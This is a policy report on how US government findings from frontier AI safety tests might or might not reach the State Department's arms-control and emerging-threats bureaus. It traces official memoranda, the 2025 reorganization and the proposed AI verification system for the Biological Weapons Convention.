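A department can be involved in several ways that are easily confused. If the president addresses a memorandum to it, its officials must follow any parts that concern them, though there may be none. If he gives it a task, they must produce something. If another agency must consult it, its officials can comment on a draft, but that agency may ignore their comments. If it belongs to a testing body such as the TRAINS taskforce, it can hear about tests in advance and offer experts. It can also receive a test's findings, whether or not it took part.

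| Document or event | State's involvement | Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, October 2024 | Addressee, with a strategy on AI norms to write and several smaller tasks | None named |
| TRAINS taskforce, November 2024 | Not an announced member | None |
| First meeting of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Co-host with Commerce | None named |
| Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Not among the center's named partners | None |
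| Action Plan, July 2025 | Tasks in diplomacy and export controls | None named |
| Proposal on verifying the biological weapons ban, September 2025 | Main department promoting it | Arms Control and Nonproliferation |
| EO 14409, June 2026 | No named role in the cyber benchmark or the framework | None |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Addressee, with a strategy to write on sharing intelligence findings | None named, probably Emerging Threats |

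### Biden's tasks for State

Biden's main request to State in NSM-25 was a strategy for promoting international norms on AI. In the published text, he gave the department 120 days, until February 21, 2025, and told it to work with the Pentagon, Commerce, Homeland Security, the US mission to the United Nations and USAID. The strategy had to cover allies, competitors and bodies such as the G7, and the norms had to match Biden's EO 14110 as closely as possible. Trump revoked that order a month before the deadline, so State's staff had to write a strategy based on a policy that the new president had rejected. State does not appear to have published the strategy.

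Biden did not choose a bureau to write the strategy, and at least three offices were plausible. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy handled much of the department's diplomacy on AI. The office of the special envoy for critical and emerging technology covered subjects including biotechnology, AI and quantum computing, according to State's announcement of the office. The arms-control bureau knew about military uses of AI. The cyber bureau seems most likely to have written the strategy, which was largely about civilian norms.

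The State Department's other tasks were even further from testing. It had to help bring foreign AI specialists into the country, train its own staff, encourage investment in AI, and help the Pentagon study whether the United States could develop AI jointly with allies. It also had to report to the President each year on all this work. Section 3.3, where Biden set out the safety tests, does not mention State.

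Biden did not name the State Department among the agencies planning the classified chemical and biological tests. The omission is surprising because other governments might mistake such tests for weapons development, and arms-control officials have to answer those accusations. Biden allowed the planners to consult "other relevant agencies", so they could have consulted State but did not have to.

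State and the institute also sat in different groups, State in the Coordination Group and the institute in TRAINS.

In November 2024, the same week that NIST announced TRAINS, State and Commerce co-hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. NIST credits both departments but does not name a State bureau. The cyber bureau or the envoy's office probably did most of State's share, because the meeting was about cooperation between governments' testing institutes, not weapons treaties. Co-hosting the meeting is good evidence of contact between the institute and State's diplomats, but it did not entitle anyone at State to see test results.

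The network later dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The center can also deal with other countries directly. It tests models with its British counterpart and has agreements with several countries on standards and staff exchanges, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies. Lutnick also told the center to represent American interests abroad, so it needs the State Department less than a purely domestic laboratory would.

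### Trump's tasks for State

The White House's Action Plan assigned State and Commerce to promote American views on AI in international bodies and resist Chinese influence there. It also assigned State to lead a plan for persuading allies to match American export controls on AI technology. Nonproliferation officials could help with this, because they have spent decades asking other countries not to sell sensitive equipment. The Action Plan does not name State in its recommendations on testing frontier models, though State might count as one of the "national security agencies" that were to help build evaluations.

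The State Department task that comes closest to handling test results is in NSPM-11. In it, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to analyze foreign AI that threatens the United States, and told the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The memorandum sets no deadline for the strategy, which covers only the director's findings about foreign AI. The center could send the director an assessment of a Chinese model, which might then reach State, but a finding about an American model would fall outside the task.

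State has also had to deal with the diplomatic effects of other departments' decisions. In July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats talking points for rebutting claims that Washington held a "kill switch" over American technology, as The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reports. Foreign governments were reacting to the administration's efforts to control AI companies' models. State can review export license applications submitted to Commerce, so its nonproliferation staff may have had a say when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, but whether they did is not public.

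### The 2025 reorganization

Rubio announced a large reorganization of the department on April 22, 2025. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reported that Rubio also planned to cut U.S.-based staff by 15%. The changes took effect in July, the same month that State's first yearly account under NSM-25 was due.

Until then, the under secretary for arms control and international security oversaw three bureaus, which handled arms control and deterrence, nonproliferation, and arms sales and military aid. The current under secretary, DiNanno (2026), described the new arrangement to senators in March 2026 in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*. Rubio merged the arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus into a single Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, created a Bureau of Emerging Threats,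 and added the existing bureaus for counterterrorism and for narcotics and law enforcement to the under secretary's portfolio. DiNanno now oversees five bureaus with a combined annual budget of $9.1 billion, most of it foreign assistance.

The merged bureau kept the expertise on weapons. It works to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and leads enforcement of the biological weapons ban. DiNanno said the two old bureaus had often been "at odds with each other". The merger could therefore make it easier to find the right person for a question that involves both a treaty and the spread of technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also expected the changes to strengthen the department's arms-control and nonproliferation work, but warned that the staffing and funding for its programs were still unknown.

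The Bureau of Emerging Threats took over leadership of the State Department's work on AI-related threats to national security, including efforts to punish adversaries who misuse AI systems. Rubio announced the bureau almost a year before State formally launched it in March 2026. ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* lists five offices in the bureau, including one for disruptive technology and one for threat assessment. The bureau's head, Anny Vu, had recently led the American embassy in China.

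Cybersecurity Dive reported that Rubio planned to put the cyber and digital policy bureau under the department's economic under secretary, although the bureau's head previously reported to the deputy secretary. Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, warned that hard security issues would probably get less attention there. It is unclear what happened to the technology envoy's office.

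The reorganization put specialists on AI threats and weapons treaties under one official, which should make it easier for them to share a test result. But neither bureau is clearly responsible for an American company's model that could help an amateur make a weapon. In his testimony, DiNanno described the work of Emerging Threats mainly in terms of what adversaries do with technology. ABC News reported that the bureau is also concerned with terrorist groups, so it could reasonably argue that such a model falls within its remit if someone brought it a finding.

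State had earlier planned a similar bureau, for cyber and emerging technology, which would have reported to the same under secretary and had 80 staff and a budget of $20.8 million. Congress's auditors found in 2020 that the department had not involved other agencies in the plan, and warned of fragmented and duplicated work, the Arms Control Association reported. It is not known whether anyone consulted the center in 2025. DiNanno did not mention it when he described the two bureaus' work.

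The America First Policy Institute treats the center and Emerging Threats as two separate "hubs" of foresight about AI. It argues that Emerging Threats, the State Department bureau, lacks a basis in law and influence over other agencies. *HR 5247*, a House bill from September 2025, would write into law the under secretary's duties, including arms control, nonproliferation and emerging threats. That would protect the arrangement from changes by a future secretary, but it would not by itself give State access to the center's results.

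### The arms-control side's own work on AI

State's arms-control officials were working on AI well before the reorganization, but mostly on how armed forces use it. In February 2023, the department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a list of voluntary commitments that more than fifty countries later endorsed. The commitments cover subjects such as human responsibility, training and the testing of military systems, but not whether a commercial chatbot could help a terrorist. In NSM-25, Biden told State to promote the declaration in the strategy he ordered, but this work had no evident connection to the institute's tests.

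Trump made a more relevant proposal on September 23, 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The 1972 convention bans developing biological weapons but has no formal system for checking that its members comply, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added one. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called Trump's declaration unexpected.

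State's arms-control staff may not have started it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post by an observer with 29 years of experience at the convention's meetings, reports a rumor in Geneva that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. got the passage into the speech late in the drafting. Neither the White House nor State published a plan.

The arms-control side did take charge afterward. On December 15, 2025, DiNanno gave the main speech at a lunchtime event in Geneva with officials from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. DiNanno suggested using AI to help countries complete the information forms they exchange under the convention, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders.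 The Trench reports that he raised verification only at the end and did not connect it to AI.

In March 2026, he told senators that his staff were trying to make the verification system a reality "in the very near term". There has been little visible progress. The convention's members met for a week of negotiations in August, and only Iran had submitted a working paper by the opening day, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). American delegates raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification. The daily reports from that session describe no American proposal for an AI system. Negotiators have one more week, starting on December 7, before their mandate runs out.

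Interest in Washington may also have faded. The security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote in a biosecurity workshop summary that the convention had "looked central" to efforts against biological weapons two years earlier (CGSR 2026), which suggests it no longer does.

The center had no visible part in any of this. The Trench's account of the Geneva event mentions nobody from Commerce among the speakers. DiNanno said his staff were working "with other agencies" but did not name any, so the center could be one of them.

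The center's absence is a pity, because much of the proposal depends on measurement. Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 research papers, ten of which conceal weapons work. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent papers, or about 200. Only nine of the 209 flagged papers, about 4%, are real cases, and each false alarm could become an accusation against a treaty member. An error rate that sounds excellent in a product demonstration could therefore make the system useless to diplomats. Somebody has to measure those rates on examples the developers have not seen, and the center's staff do this kind of work every week. In Geneva, an audience member asked how anyone could ensure that the AI worked, and the speakers avoided the question.

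Good measurements would not get the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to agree on verification. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, argues that an AI system could help members collect and compare the information they already share, but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

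### Tracing a finding from the tester to a treaty meeting

In a hypothetical case, the center tests an unreleased American model and finds that beginners who use it get much further toward making a chemical weapon than beginners who don't. An American delegate, about to attend the annual meeting of Chemical Weapons Convention members in The Hague, would like to warn the other countries that a technical barrier is now lower. The next table shows what the public rules provided for at each step.

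| Step | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester tells the developer | Required by NSM-25 | Still required | No published requirement, though the testing agreement may include one |
| Tester tells the White House | Required for early tests and in a yearly report | Yearly report still required | **No written route** |
| Someone tells State | Only "as appropriate" | Only "as appropriate" | **No written route** for an American model |
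| State finds the right bureau | **No written route** between AI and weapons staff | **No written route**, but both report to one under secretary | The same as in 2025 |
| State tells the delegate what to say | Ordinary instructions, with no known rule on test findings | The same | The same |

In late 2024, the national security adviser should have received the finding and could have passed it to State, but did not have to. The best recipient there would have been the arms-control bureau's office for the chemical weapons treaty. The State Department's *Office of Chemical and Biological Weapons Affairs*, an archived page from January 2021, describes the office as leading the department's work on the global ban and assessing whether countries comply. An official there would have understood the finding at once, but the institute had no instruction to call the office.

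NSM-25 was still in force a year later, and the route to the State Department had become shorter. Rubio had been both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser since May 2025, so a report to the adviser would have reached him, and he could have passed it to DiNanno. But this depended on Rubio holding both posts, and on the center still following NSM-25 when NIST was citing only the newer documents.

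By December 2026, the written duties no longer exist. The center's officials report informally to the White House, where someone might tell State. The new classified benchmark would not help because it covers only hacking. If the model were Chinese, the delegate would be more likely to hear about it, because the center might publish an assessment or the intelligence director might include the finding in the analysis that State is supposed to share with allies. American diplomats could therefore know more about the dangers of Chinese models than about the dangers of American ones.

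A finding might also reach State through another department. The Pentagon belongs to TRAINS, and its treaty management office oversees compliance with the chemical and biological conventions. But the Pentagon's announced members are its AI office and the NSA, so someone would still have to pass the finding to the treaty office. The Energy Department may be a more likely route, since its laboratories belong to TRAINS and one of its scientific advisers spoke alongside DiNanno in Geneva. The America First Policy Institute reports that Emerging Threats has a strong relationship with State's own intelligence bureau, and that bureau might see a classified version of the finding.

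Even a well-informed delegate might not be free to discuss the finding, which could contain secret threat information and the developer's trade secrets. A terrorist might also learn from a public warning which model to try. The delegate could leave out the model's name and say only that AI can now help beginners past a step that used to stop them. State would presumably check that statement with the center, the intelligence agencies and the company, but no published rule establishes who makes the final decision.

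### Should the bureaus be part of the testing?

The main reason to include the arms-control bureau is its knowledge of how weapons programs succeed and fail. Its staff assess other countries' compliance with the chemical and biological treaties, so they can tell testers which obstacles have mattered in practice. They could also advise on how to run a test without appearing to break a treaty. A national laboratory that asks a model for help with nerve agents, then checks the answers with real chemicals, may be acting lawfully for protective purposes. A hostile government could still describe the same work as an American weapons program, so it would be better to consult the bureau before the test than after such an accusation.

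State could also help respond to findings that one company can't address alone. A developer can fix its own closed model, but it cannot recall a foreign open-weight model from the internet or make another country's laboratories check who is ordering dangerous chemicals. Those responses require action by other governments, which State is responsible for persuading.

Secrecy is the strongest reason for keeping the bureaus out. Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and diplomats regularly talk to foreigners. Companies might be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if they thought its weaknesses could come up in a negotiation. This is a reasonable argument for withholding names and technical details, but the arms-control staff already handle secrets about nuclear and chemical weapons, so they could probably be trusted with a summary.

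Speed is another reason not to involve the bureaus. Under EO 14409 the government has a model for at most 30 days, and nobody wants a test to wait while another department approves the questions. The America First Policy Institute puts the center's staff at only 20 to 30 people, who have little time for extra meetings. The first response to most findings is domestic, because the developer can add a safeguard within days, while the treaty members in The Hague meet once a year.

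The bureaus probably do not need to take part in every test. Most results will be scores slightly higher than the last model's, which diplomats cannot use. The bureaus' advice would be useful when agencies design chemical and biological tests, and they should hear about the rare result showing that a model changes what an amateur can do. A short written rule could provide for both without slowing ordinary work. It would name the kind of finding that triggers a report, the official at State who receives it, and the person who can approve its use abroad.

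Outside groups have suggested mechanisms that could include such a rule. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes a system to warn of dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to help with biological and chemical weapons. The America First Policy Institute wants the center to send a quarterly report, with a classified annex, to cabinet secretaries and other senior officials, including the Secretary of State. The report would mainly cover competition with other countries, so it might omit a finding about an American model.

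### What the silence can mean

The center and the arms-control bureaus may have been in contact even though no public evidence shows it. NSM-25 had a classified annex and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11, and either could give State a role in testing. State may also be among the TRAINS participants that NIST has not named. Officials telephone each other, lend each other staff and attend the same classified briefings, normally without leaving a public record. If the center had told the arms-control bureau about a dangerous model, both would have had good reasons to keep it secret.

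State's records have also become harder to search since its October 2026 cable on "super intelligence", which DiMolfetta and Heckman reported applies to emails, speeches and websites too. A search for contacts with the center has to include both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", as well as the old and new names of State's bureaus.

Still, the lack of any public mention of the bureaus' involvement is some evidence against it. Agencies like to publicize their partnerships, and NIST has named the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and Homeland Security many times. DiNanno did not mention the center when he told senators about AI threats and the verification system, though he had an obvious chance to. The bureaus and the center have many colleagues in common, so they have probably had occasional contact, but regular participation in testing seems unlikely. A current list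 of TRAINS members would settle part of the question, and Congress could settle more of it by asking DiNanno whether his staff have ever seen an unpublished result from the center.
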